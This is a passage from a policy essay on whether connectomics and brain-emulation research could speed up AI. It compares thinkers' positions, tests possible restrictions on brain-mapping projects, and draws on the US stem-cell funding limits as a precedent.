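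IFP's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, a proposal by Marblestone and Payne, uses similar reasoning to ask Congress for $150 million over five years. The money would go toward mapping the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social habits: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies. Researchers hope that comparing the brains will reveal reward circuits that could guide the design of AI. The cortex samples mapped so far are of little use for this because they leave out the brain's deep structures.

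Nobody has shown that a circuit from a vole would make an AI system more cooperative. The circuit's signals might depend on a body, or on what the rest of the vole's brain has learned. Byrnes worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, so he would prefer human maps.

IFP's proposal also weakens Byrnes's claim that mapping would do little for AI capability. Besides safer reward signals, IFP promises training in "brain-inspired AI engineering" and a wiring template for more efficient computer chips. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) lists "more human-like AI" among the reasons to map large brains. Payne leads E11 Bio, which is developing the barcoding method, so he has reason to advertise every possible use. But if even half of these promises came true, mapping would speed up AI more than Byrnes expects.

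### Where the two writers disagree

Byrnes and the essayist disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Byrnes would guess, with low confidence, that a project described only as "whole brain emulation" was harmful. The essayist is unsure about a project that only made brain maps, and agrees that a map alone would not produce an emulation.

Byrnes and the essayist differ over how much a whole-brain map would add. Byrnes argues that anything it showed about a small patch of cortex would already be available from cheaper studies of such patches. Catalogues of gene activity also cover the cell types of the mouse cortex, so he thinks it is too late to keep most of this information from AI developers. The essayist replies that human cortex may differ from mouse cortex in ways that matter, and that a published connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. Byrnes's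 argument seems stronger for the mouse, since its cortex repeats much of its design and researchers have examined it thoroughly. The human case is less clear because there is far less data.

They also disagree about whether anyone could use a brain map without understanding it. Byrnes compares the attempt to simulating every transistor in the 1972 video game *Pong*, which he says the fastest modern computer could not do in real time. Someone who understood the game could write a version that ran on almost any computer.

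Byrnes makes the same point with biological examples. An animal that feels sick a few hours after trying a new food learns to avoid that food. Molecular changes in its cortex begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last for up to eight hours, so a researcher who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds could not make sense of the data. He also cites a group of about thirty neurons that control the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Scientists know how these neurons connect, but after decades of work they still cannot fully explain what the circuit does.

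These examples are good evidence that faithful copying will be hard, but weaker evidence that a bad copy would be useless to an AI developer, who doesn't need an accurate emulation of a mouse. The essayist fears that a crude emulation could become capable after training, and the difficulty of understanding thirty lobster neurons doesn't rule that out. Byrnes's pessimism also makes emulation projects look more dangerous, because if copying requires understanding, any team that succeeds must first learn how the brain's algorithms work.

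The remaining disagreement is about how much risk to accept. Byrnes would accept a small chance of speeding up AI in return for a good chance of learning something important about alignment. He argues that developers can build AGI without knowing how human kindness works, so they have little reason to find out unless someone pays for the research. The essayist suspects that research which avoids the core of how intelligence works will be safe but unable to solve alignment. The essayist also thinks that funders have misjudged such trade-offs before and should be wary of new ones, because a good one may exist but they have no reliable way to recognise it.

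The essayist estimates, using deliberately rough numbers, that shortening a 30-year pause on AI to 28 years would not be worth a 0.1 percentage point increase in the chance of solving alignment within ten years. On that view, each year of the pause is worth at least 0.05 percentage points. Byrnes could accept that valuation and still want the maps, because he doesn't think they would bring AGI forward by anything close to two years. If they brought it forward by a week, a gain of 0.1 points would be worth about a hundred times as much as the lost time, at 0.05 points per year.

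Timing also complicates Byrnes's case. He puts the chance that AGI is more than twenty years away below 50%, and he hopes for a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 if money is short. AGI might well arrive before researchers learned much from the connectome. Maps of small mammals could come much sooner, but they are the least likely to reveal what is special about human drives. The essayist expects AGI later, which would give researchers more time to use a map but also give AI developers more time to exploit it.

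### What brain data has given AI so far

The best test so far is MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The American intelligence agencies' research arm funded it partly in the hope of improving machine learning. The map contains more than half a billion synapses, according to the McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025).

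The benefits announced so far are for neuroscience. Princeton University (2025) reports surprising findings about how neurons relate to each other and what particular types of neuron respond to. Scientists have also used the data to build a "digital twin" of the mouse's brain, so they can try ideas on it before testing them in a laboratory. A former Princeton student who worked on the project founded Zetta AI, but the company's business is brain mapping. In each case, AI has helped neuroscience rather than the other way round.

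No published study seems to have measured what MICrONS contributed to any leading AI system. This is only mild evidence for Byrnes's view that cortical maps reveal little about learning, because the main results came out in 2025 and companies don't always disclose where their ideas come from. MICrONS also covers only a tiny part of one animal's brain, so it cannot show what a map of a whole human cortex would reveal.

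Over the longer history of AI, brain research has contributed to some advances but not others. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells. Convolutional networks, which became the standard way for computers to recognise images, were inspired by experiments on the visual cortex of cats. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, drew heavily on research on animal behaviour. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came from work on machine translation in 2017 and wasn't derived from brain data. Companies have since improved these models mainly with more computing power and data and better training.

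AI has taken a few general ideas from neuroscience, most of them from small experiments. If that pattern continues, the next useful idea could come from almost any laboratory that studies learning, and a limit on large mapping projects would not stop it. The essayist thinks little has transferred so far because neuroscientists still understand so little. That may be right, but it means the past record can't count against the theory, and nobody can test it until the research is much further along.

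Some investors evidently expect brain research to pay off. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million to search for the brain's core algorithm, and Astera Neuro, which has a similar plan. If one of them finds the algorithm, later emulation research would reveal much less that AI developers could use, and the essayist concedes that racing to finish an emulation might then be worthwhile.

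### Whether the leak matters if AI is already advancing

AI companies are making rapid progress without brain data, so a little help from neuroscience might make no practical difference. One commenter on the essay argues that companies will reach superintelligence anyway if governments don't stop AI development, and that they won't be able to use leaked neuroscience findings if governments do.

The essayist answers that a ban would be hardest to enforce against new ideas that need little computing power. Brain research could keep producing such ideas throughout a pause, and each would make the ban easier to break in secret. This argument holds only if the pause lasts long enough for neuroscience to make real progress, which probably means decades.

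The essayist also accuses supporters of emulation of inconsistency. They want emulations because human minds can do things that AI cannot, but if that is true, the research must at some point put those abilities into a computer, where AI developers could take them. This is a good reply to people who value emulations for their intelligence. It works less well against Salamon, who argues that emulations would be safer largely because they start with human values. That safety could make an emulation worth having even if it had no ability that AI lacked.

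Djbinder, by contrast, thinks that even smaller, cheaper models distilled from emulations would probably lose out to purpose-built AI. The same reasoning implies that AI companies would gain little from partial emulations, and that humanity would gain little even from finished ones. On present trends, this seems the most plausible view. It would be wrong if today's methods stalled before reaching AGI, or if the brain turned out to learn from experience far more efficiently, in a way developers could copy.

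### What each side would restrict

The table applies these views to particular kinds of research. Some entries are inferences from the writers' general positions.

| Research | The essayist | Byrnes | Djbinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects aiming at a human emulation | Stop | Usually harmful, but judge each plan | No need to restrict; poor value for money |
| How the cortex learns | Stop work that reveals the main algorithms | Better late than early | No need to restrict |
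| Whole-brain wiring maps | Unsure; wary of publishing them | Fund | No need to restrict |
| Steering circuits | Mostly leave alone | Fund first | No need to restrict |
| Other neuroscience | Mostly leave alone, and fund some | Mostly leave alone | No need to restrict |

Byrnes and the essayist both oppose fast AI progress, but neither has much reason to restrict the classification of mouse neurons, because catalogues of them already exist. It is harder to decide whether to restrict expansion microscopy and segmentation, because the same tools could map both the steering circuits that Byrnes wants to understand and the cortex that the essayist wants to keep poorly understood.

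A funder who took both writers seriously could pay for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem alone. This would provide much of what Byrnes wants without adding to knowledge of the cortex. But researchers would lose track of fibres that run to and from the rest of the brain, and the laboratory would still have equipment that could map a cortex next.

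## What else the research is for, and where a restriction could draw its line

Researchers can use the equipment that maps a vole's brain to examine a tumour or a damaged kidney as well. Most people who use these tools have no interest in emulation. How much a restriction would hinder their work depends on what it forbids.

### Results so far

Neuron classification has produced the clearest medical result. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine. In 2022 researchers at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts sorted these neurons from donated human brains into ten types by their gene activity. In people who had died with Parkinson's or a related dementia, one type had declined far more than the others. Inherited risk of the disease also appeared to act mainly through that type. These findings, which required no wiring map, give drug developers a more specific type of cell to protect.

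The results of connectomics are more scientific than medical. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) reports that a cubic millimetre of human cortex removed during an epilepsy operation contains 57,000 cells, 150 million synapses and 230 millimetres of blood vessels. An axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's output) usually formed a single synapse on each neuron it reached in this sample, but a few axons formed up to about 50 on the same neuron. These connections are probably very strong, but one map cannot show their function or whether they are related to the patient's epilepsy.

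Doctors would learn more from comparing many maps than from studying one. Jun Axup of E11 Bio, interviewed by Balwit, likens the first connectome to the first human genome, which served mainly as a reference until sequencing became cheap enough for comparisons. Axup's colleague Andrew Payne hopes that maps will reveal new drug targets. Alzheimer's disease destroys synapses, and researchers have linked schizophrenia to weak connections between the frontal and temporal parts of the brain. The neurotechnologist Patrick Mineault is more doubtful, because synapses form and disappear and their shape does not always reveal their strength. No approved treatment appears to have come from a connectome yet. The benefits lost to a restriction on connectomics would therefore mostly be future ones, which could be very large or close to nothing.

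Expansion microscopy has been useful outside the brain. In minimal change disease, a kidney disorder, tiny projections on the kidney's filtering cells flatten out. An ordinary light microscope cannot show this, so pathologists have relied on electron microscopes. In 2017 researchers in Massachusetts adapted the technique to hospital biopsies and diagnosed the disease with a light microscope. Expanding breast tissue also helped software classify early lesions on which pathologists often disagree.

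Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images behind the fruit fly connectome, wants to use fast electron microscopes on the rest of the body as well. The US National Science Foundation is giving $19 million to a five-year project he leads at the University of Vermont with the University of California San Diego. In WAMC's *University of Vermont receives federal grant for advanced brain imaging research* (2026), Bock suggests using the microscopes to study how lungs inflate, how tumours form and how immune cells move. He also wants to take on smaller projects for researchers without access to such equipment, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). A limit on buying or building fast electron microscopes would hold back this work as well as brain mapping.

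A sensible limit on brain mapping would not affect some of the benefits that people credit to imaging. Baum's article in Scientific American mentions pollution monitoring and landmine detection, but these use very different instruments.

### What "dual use" has meant in neuroscience

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Until recently, most of the worry about it concerned viruses and bacteria, according to the University of Basel's *From Healthcare to Warfare* (2018). The worry spread to neuroscience as armed forces began to fund devices that might detect lies or change how soldiers feel and think.

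The Royal Society's *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012) describes two military goals for neuroscience. Armed forces want to improve their own side's performance, for example by using brain scans to select recruits who learn quickly, or drugs to counteract lack of sleep. They also want to impair the enemy's performance, and here the Royal Society was most concerned about chemicals that knock people out.

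Russian special forces used such a chemical in 2002, when armed Chechen separatists were holding about 800 hostages in a Moscow theatre. The Russian forces released a mixture of fentanyl-like drugs through the ventilation system, and 129 hostages died. The Royal Society concluded that nobody can make a completely safe weapon of this kind, because the people who breathe it in differ in size, age and health. It recommended that neuroscientists learn about misuse early in their training, and that governments settle whether the Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use these chemicals.

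The study does not cover emulation. Its terms of reference list drugs and ways of delivering them, functional brain imaging, neural interfaces and brain stimulation. None of its ten recommendations concerns emulation or the mapping of neural connections.

The Human Brain Project was a ten-year European programme that ended in 2023. The European Commission launched it with a promise to create the world's largest facility for developing "the most detailed model of the brain". In December 2018, the project's ethics group published an opinion on dual use that replaces the division between civilian and military research with four areas of concern: political, security, intelligence and military uses.

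In *Opinion on 'Responsible Dual Use' Political, Security, Intelligence and Military Research*, Aicardi, Bitsch and colleagues call research for these areas "of concern" if its results might threaten the peace, health, safety, security or well-being of citizens, or if the people doing it might have failed to consider such uses responsibly. Ulnicane (2020), who worked on the opinion, describes it in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*. Her examples from it include soldier enhancement, the manipulation of emotions, and weapons that choose their own targets. Neither these examples nor the opinion's published summary mentions emulation.

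The two groups were concerned with the use of neuroscience to drug, interrogate, manipulate or attack people, and with good reason, since militaries were already funding that research. Someone who wants to restrict neuroscience because of emulation therefore cannot simply ask governments to apply the existing work on dual use.

### Why emulation fits the usual test badly

*The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the full US National Institutes of Health (NIH) definition of "dual use research of concern". The definition covers life-science research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield something that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety, crops and other plants, animals, the environment, materials or national security.

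The main obstacle is the word "directly". Before a mouse connectome could contribute to a harmful human emulation, other people would have to work out how neurons respond and change, map a brain 2,400 times as large, build a working model from the map, and run the model in a harmful way. If there were five such steps, each with an even chance of happening, the mouse map would have about a 3% chance of leading to harm, and people would have five later opportunities to prevent it. A reviewer who stopped the map on these grounds would also have to stop a large part of biology.

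The harm would also come from a combination of results, whereas in pathogen research a single paper can contain most of a recipe. Shiu's model of the fly brain needed work that FlyWire credits to several teams. One team took the images, and others reconstructed the neurons, detected the synapses automatically, and predicted which chemical each neuron releases. A reviewer who read the papers individually would not have found a fly emulation in any of them.

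"Misapplied" also fits poorly, because the people in Baum's scenario lose their livelihoods when companies use emulations as intended. It is also unclear whether an emulation that suffered would count as a member of the public or an animal. The Human Brain Project's definition is broader but has a similar gap. It would cover the copies of Emma that Bradley and Saad imagine armies buying, but probably not the copies that do office work. It also protects citizens, and Emma is not one.

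European funding rules would not restrict emulation either. The programme that funded the Human Brain Project required research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications", and a company selling emulations to do accounting could easily meet that requirement. Ulnicane adds that the rules take their definition of dual use from export controls, which cover goods, software and technologies. Many basic scientists conclude that dual use has nothing to do with them.

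A supporter of restriction could reply that governments should change the test. The Human Brain Project's opinion recommends that an advisory body oversee all EU-funded research with political, security, intelligence or military potential, and that the EU look beyond what researchers intend. Such a body could review whole programmes instead of single papers, so it would be much better able to notice that an atlas, a wiring map and a set of recordings were together bringing a working emulation of a mouse brain closer.

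It would still face what Ulnicane calls the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change. Open data makes this worse, because the body could not control who used a map after its release. According to Research Professional News, the ethics group said open science makes it hard to manage how people apply brain research.

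The group's general advice was to concentrate on harmful uses. The Human Brain Project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) repeats it, on the grounds that both military and civilian bodies can fund research and that it is not always clear what counts as misuse. For emulation, this advice favours rules on how people run and treat emulations. A restriction meant to delay emulation would have to apply much earlier in the process.

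### Six lines, tested on five projects

A workable line must depend on something a grant officer or inspector can check. The table shows how six possible lines would apply to real projects. The cell-type atlas is the Allen Institute's Cell Types Database, which describes neurons by their shape, genes and electrical behaviour. MICrONS is the project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. "Wiring map" means one that shows individual synapses. The thresholds are illustrative, and no government or funder has proposed them.

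| What the rule forbids | Cell-type atlas | MICrONS mouse cortex | Human cortex sample | Whole-fly connectome | Planned whole-mouse connectome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging brain tissue in more detail than 50 nanometres | Continues | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Wiring maps of more than 10 cubic millimetres of one brain | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Wiring maps of mammals | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues | Stops |
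| Wiring maps of human tissue | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Linking a wiring map to recordings from the same brain | Continues | Recording and mapping continue separately | Continues | Continues | Continues, if nobody recorded from that mouse |
| Running a brain model in a closed loop with a body | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

**Image resolution** is easy to state as a number, but limiting it would do the most damage. A limit would stop every wiring map in the table, even the fly's, and would prevent researchers from using electron microscopes to count synapses in a tiny tissue sample from someone with Alzheimer's disease. If it covered all tissue rather than just brains, it would also end the kidney diagnoses.

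The limit would also have to apply to the tissue, not the microscope. If the tissue is expanded to 16 times its original size, as in LICONN, an ordinary light microscope can show details about 20 nanometres across. A rule that required licences only for powerful microscopes would not cover this method. Such a rule would also become harder to enforce for electron microscopes. SmartEM scans each sample quickly, uses machine learning to find the important details, and spends most of its time on those. It makes common single-beam electron microscopes about seven times as fast, according to the Harvard Gazette. One of its developers expects that, with further improvements, these microscopes will match the performance of "a very expensive and rare machine".

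**The volume of tissue** separates emulation from medicine much better, because a pathologist can learn a lot from a tiny piece of brain, while an emulation needs nearly all of it. The limit could be far higher than 10 cubic millimetres and still work. A limit of 1,000 would let researchers map as many entire mouse brains as they liked, which they need to do to compare healthy and diseased animals, but less than 0.1% of a human brain. But laboratories could develop nearly all the methods for a human map on mice, and the limit might then be the only thing preventing a human map.

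A restriction by **species** would be the easiest to check, since a mouse is easy to tell from a fly. But a ban on wiring maps of mammals seems badly aimed. Medicine would lose maps of the animals it learns most from. Researchers could still study how structure relates to function in flies and fish, where Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn rules that apply to mammals. If the lack of those rules is the bottleneck for emulation, the ban would allow the research that determines when emulation arrives, and stop mapping that could be done later without changing that date.

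A ban on mapping **human tissue** at this resolution would stop little research today, because few laboratories do it, but it would stop some of the research closest to patients. Mice do not naturally develop schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease, so researchers can only approximate these conditions in them. The effect of a ban would also depend heavily on its wording. A ban on wiring maps would have allowed the Parkinson's study, while a ban on all detailed study of human neurons would have prevented it and would also remove the human cells from the Allen Institute's atlas.

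**Linking a map to recordings** is the most interesting of the six for someone who wants delay, because it affects the data that modellers lack most. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, neuroscientists thought emulation was considerably more likely to be possible if researchers had recordings from the animal whose brain they preserved. A rule against linking the two would spare all neuron classification, most wiring maps and almost all medical imaging. It would stop the projects that produce the best existing datasets for learning how a circuit's structure produces its activity, including the zebrafish project in which one larva supplies both the recording and the map. That would be a serious loss to basic neuroscience, though few treatments seem likely to depend on this work soon.

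**A closed loop** exists when a brain model moves a body, real or simulated, and the body's senses feed back into the model. A ban on closed loops would have stopped Eon's fly and the BAAIWorm model, but it would not affect any of the five projects and would leave nearly all of medicine unaffected. The main exception is the kind of prosthesis that Carboncopies describes, which would replace part of a patient's brain with a model of it. Legislators would have to exempt such devices without also exempting everything that leads up to a full emulation. They would also have to avoid banning existing implants that detect and respond to seizures, which form a loop with a body but do not copy a brain.

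The ban on closed loops would therefore spare the most medicine, followed by a generous limit on volume and the rule on linked recordings. But sparing medicine often conflicts with delaying emulation. The ban on closed loops would not slow data collection, and the volume limit would slow only mapping, which is probably not the bottleneck. The rule on linked recordings looks like the best compromise in theory, but it is one of the easiest to evade.

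### Splitting and relabelling

Two laboratories could get around the rule on linked recordings by dividing the work. One would record from a mouse and publish the results, and the other would map the same mouse's brain and publish the map. Anyone with both datasets could then line up the blood vessels and cell bodies to identify the recorded neurons, much as the MICrONS researchers did. To prevent this, a regulator would have to forbid recording from any animal whose brain might later be mapped, which would interfere with much ordinary research.

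Researchers could also split a large map among several projects. They already cut brains into blocks, image each block and join the images. For the male fly, software smoothed over the gaps between blocks with a form of generative AI, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. Under a limit of 10 cubic millimetres per project, 50 projects could cover a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. The limit should therefore apply to each brain, whoever does the work. Pieces from 50 different mice would not fit together, so the laboratories would have to share one animal, and this would probably be visible in their records.

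Splitting a human brain among projects would be far more conspicuous. It would take about 120,000 projects at 10 cubic millimetres each, and 1,200 even at 1,000 cubic millimetres each. This is another reason to prefer a generous, strictly enforced volume limit to a low one with many exceptions.

A closed loop is easy to split, because the brain model and the body can run on different computers owned by different companies. The developers could also do without a body, either by playing recorded sights and sounds to the model and reading its responses, or by letting it communicate only in text. Lawyers could argue over whether the result was a closed loop, but the answer would matter little to Metzinger, who worries about whether the model can suffer.

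Relabelling works best against rules that depend on a project's purpose. WAMC introduces Bock's project in Vermont as an effort to map the human brain, while Bock says that a big part of its purpose is to apply brain-mapping technology to other tissues. Both descriptions might be fair, so a project could end up on the permitted side of a line without anyone being dishonest. Surgeons who remove a tumour often take some of the surrounding brain, so a laboratory could map healthy human cortex as part of a cancer study. Rules about species, volume or resolution avoid this problem because they apply to the tissue and the images, whatever the researchers intend.

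None of the six rules stops the cell-type atlas, and some modellers can build large simulations without a wiring map. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, SciTechDaily reports. Its developers took the neurons' properties from the Cell Types Database and the connections from an atlas that shows how regions are linked but not which neuron connects to which. They hope to use the model to study how seizures spread and to test treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

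The model does not emulate any particular mouse, and most of its detailed wiring is a statistical guess. But the Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov says the long-term goal is to build whole-brain models, "eventually even human models". All six rules would allow this project to continue, because the model uses no synapse-level map and has no body. A rule that stopped it would have to restrict either the running of large brain models for medical research or the atlas, which is the kind of work that helped identify the vulnerable cells in Parkinson's disease.

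## Who pays for the research, and what withholding money does

A funder could adopt any of these lines without a law by refusing to pay for work that crosses it. The effect would depend on how much of the field's money the funder controls and who else is willing to pay. The United States placed a similar limit on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, and economists have since measured its effects.

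### Where the money comes from

NIH's BRAIN Initiative is probably the most important public funder of precursor research. Much of its money goes to classifying neurons. NIH projected that the 11 grants in its cell atlas network would cost $100 million a year for five years, according to the University of California, San Francisco. The initiative's connectomics programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, is much smaller. NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects to develop innovative technologies* describes 11 grants projected to total $150 million over five years, or about $30 million a year.

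A $33 million NIH project led from Harvard is using two 91-beam electron microscopes to image part of a mouse's hippocampal formation, a region involved in memory. Google Research is a partner. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard calls the project "a proof-of-concept prequel to doing a whole mouse brain" in Mindplex's *First map of neural connections of a mouse brain*.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), another US agency, spends less but tends to pay for shared methods. Besides its recent $19 million for Bock's project, in 2020 it awarded more than $50 million over five years to four teams, according to UT Austin's *International project to delve into the mysteries of brain connections* (2020). One team planned to test a new form of electron microscopy in several laboratories and then standardise it for general use.

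Other governments run large brain programmes. The Human Brain Project had a budget of about €600 million, and the EU has since given smaller sums to EBRAINS, the data and computing service the project created. China began a national brain programme in 2021 with a reported 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) for its first five years. Japan has paid for maps of the marmoset brain since 2014. These programmes also cover subjects such as dementia and brain-inspired computing, so their totals don't show how much they spend on connectomics.

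Private money matters too. Wellcome has an endowment of tens of billions of pounds and would not need a legislature's approval to pay for a mouse connectome. E11 Bio, which is developing its own barcodes, is a non-profit. Google contributes staff and software. The head of its connectomics team, Viren Jain, also advises the Allen Institute and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's imaging programme, according to the biographical note in an essay he wrote with Lichtman.

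These sources often pay for different parts of the same result. According to The Transmitter, Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind FlyWire at a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation. The BRAIN Initiative supported the team that turned them into a map, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *UVM Larner scientist maps fruit fly brain*. Eon, a private company, then based its fly on the published map. If the BRAIN Initiative had refused to fund the team, the images would still have existed, and another funder might have paid for the mapping.

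### How a funder could refuse

A funder could exclude a topic, attach conditions to its grants, require an extra review for large projects, or control what grant holders release. Each option would need the agreement of different people. The table compares NIH with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme.

| Decision | NIH | Horizon Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Congress, every year | European Parliament and member states, mostly in seven-year plans |
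| Forbidden topics | Congress, or the president within existing law | The regulation that created the programme |
| Topics invited | NIH staff | European Commission, with a committee of member states |
| Choice of projects | Outside scientists score them; NIH officials choose | Outside experts rank them; EU officials award the grants |
| Terms of the grant | NIH, following federal rules | European Commission, following the regulation |

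**Excluding a topic** from funding has precedents in the European Union and the United States. Horizon Europe's regulation forbids funding for human reproductive cloning and for creating human embryos solely for research. The US Dickey-Wicker Amendment of 1995 bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. A similar clause could bar funding for wiring maps of human brain tissue.

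Such a clause can be less durable than it looks. Under Dickey-Wicker, the Clinton administration prepared to fund research on embryonic stem cells that others had extracted, reasoning that the cells themselves were not embryos. George W. Bush allowed funding only for cells that already existed in August 2001, and Barack Obama removed that limit in 2009. An exclusion that depends on the president's policy may last only a few years, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to delay emulation by decades.

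**Conditions on grants** are more flexible, and NIH already uses them to steer connectomics. A BRAIN CONNECTS funding notice, reproduced by the New Jersey Institute of Technology, specifies which species applicants should study and how finely they should map them. A technology must be able to show connections between cells at the level of synapses in mice, and which regions the long fibres connect in humans and other primates. These are minimum requirements, but NIH could turn the requirement for humans into a maximum by changing a few words.

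A funder's conditions can also affect work it does not pay for. After 2001, American scientists could study new stem cell lines with private money, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work physically and organisationally separate. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources from other things. A similar rule for connectomics could forbid laboratories to use federally funded microscopes for a map excluded from federal funding.

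**Extra review** would require the least change to the current system. Outside scientists already score each proposal, and NIH then favours those most relevant to its priorities, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Officials could therefore turn down a mapping project that scored well without announcing a restriction. A formal review for maps above 10 cubic millimetres would be more transparent and affect few projects. But if the reviewers were neuroscientists, many of them would want the map to be made.

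**Restricting access to data** would reverse current practice. Under an NIH grant, Lichtman's team is to make all its data and tools public, according to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, and anyone can download FlyWire's data. NIH could instead hold new maps on a secure server and give access only to approved researchers. Hospitals could still compare diseased and healthy tissue, but a company that wanted to build an emulation would have to request access. Small laboratories would lose more than large ones because they depend more on other people's data.

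### What the stem cell limits did

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, using money from the biotechnology company Geron. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal grants could pay for research on existing stem cell lines (self-renewing colonies of these cells) but not for making or studying new ones. He placed no limit on private or state money.

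Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research American scientists would have done without this policy. They counted the later papers that cited 16 important articles on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy, separating American papers from foreign ones by the address of the main contact author. For comparison, they did the same for 51 articles on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. Both fields had begun with American breakthroughs in 1998, but no government restricted RNA interference research, and few scientists could easily move between the two fields.

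In simplified form, the comparison is:

R = (S_US / S_other) ÷ (G_US / G_other)

S_US is the growth in the number of American papers citing the stem cell articles, from before the policy to after it, and S_other is the growth in the number of foreign ones. G_US and G_other are the same quantities for RNA interference. If the policy had no effect, R should be about 1. Dividing by the RNA interference figures corrects for changes that affected American science in general, such as the rise of research in Asia. The full model also adjusts for each article's age and how often scientists normally cite it.

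American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The August announcement can't explain much of the decline in 2001, because research in this field took roughly six months to a year to reach publication. But after the 2000 election, the new administration had put all stem cell proposals at NIH on hold, and uncertainty about future funding may have done as much damage as the rules did. The policy also partly relaxed the existing limits, since the Clinton administration had invited proposals but never paid for any. Furman and colleagues measured how far research fell short of the path the field had seemed to be on.

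### Who replaced the federal money

Across the whole period, output fell about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. Only the top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, which had about $50 million in donations by 2006 and kept its embryonic work apart from federally funded research. Less famous universities could rarely raise that much.

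Scientists also found partners abroad. The number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001, but Furman and colleagues detected no effect in later years. Britain, Israel and Singapore were among the countries with permissive rules and established researchers.

New Jersey was the first state to award research grants, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. California committed $3 billion, according to Science 2.0's *The academic biomedical workforce is aging and it will affect academic funding*. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) reports that states provided $250 million in 2007 alone, compared with the $88 million that NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2008. But Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the money states had approved by 2007 had become research grants.

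Vakili and colleagues, however, conclude that the policy had no significant overall effect on American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found American authors on 34% of them, the same share as for RNA interference and slightly more than for other stem cell research.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers from the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the years when the policy hurt most barely affect their total. Furman and colleagues looked at those years separately. Together the studies suggest that research slumped sharply for about three years and then recovered, with little effect on the decade's totals.

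Vakili and colleagues also compared countries. Those with restrictive laws or strong cultural objections, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, but 28% of those on other stem cells and 25% of those on RNA interference. These countries might have done less embryonic stem cell research anyway, since the same factors that made their laws strict may also have discouraged scientists. Still, the gap lasted throughout the decade, which suggests that national rules covering everyone restrict a field more than the loss of one funder does.

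The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the American limits increased stem cell funding and research worldwide by mobilising states, industry and donors. The early slump makes this hard to accept for the first few years. But Vakili and colleagues cite interviews from China, India and Brazil that partly support it, in which people saw American reluctance as an opportunity to enter the field.

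For someone who wants to delay a technology, the world's output matters more than America's share. The estimated shortfalls from 2001 to 2007, counting each year equally, add up to nearly three years of lost American output. If Americans would otherwise have written a third of the world's papers, the world lost about one year of output over those seven years. That is probably too high, because Furman and colleagues' method counts extra research abroad as an American shortfall. They report no significant worldwide difference between stem cell research and RNA interference, though a study designed to compare countries could easily miss a slowdown of this size.

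### How far the precedent applies to brain mapping

Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around funding limits most readily when a field is exciting, other money is available and they reject the reasons for the limits. Connectomics probably meets all three conditions. BRAIN CONNECTS costs about $30 million a year, similar to the roughly $24 million the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. A few rich donors could cover either amount, but it would be harder for them to replace the cell atlas network's $100 million a year.

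A policy closer to the 2001 one would let NIH fund the analysis of existing brain maps but not the making of new ones. The comparison suggests this would have less effect than the 2001 policy did. The mouse cells used to grow the approved stem cell lines had contaminated most of them, so few were useful for treating patients and scientists had a strong reason to want new ones. FlyWire's map has no such defect, and modellers could work on it for years.

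Brain mapping depends more on expensive equipment than stem cell research does. A stem cell biologist in 2002 could keep a small, separate private laboratory, but few universities could buy a second set of electron microscopes. Expansion microscopy reduces this difference because it doesn't need an electron microscope.

### The BRAIN Initiative's shrinking budget

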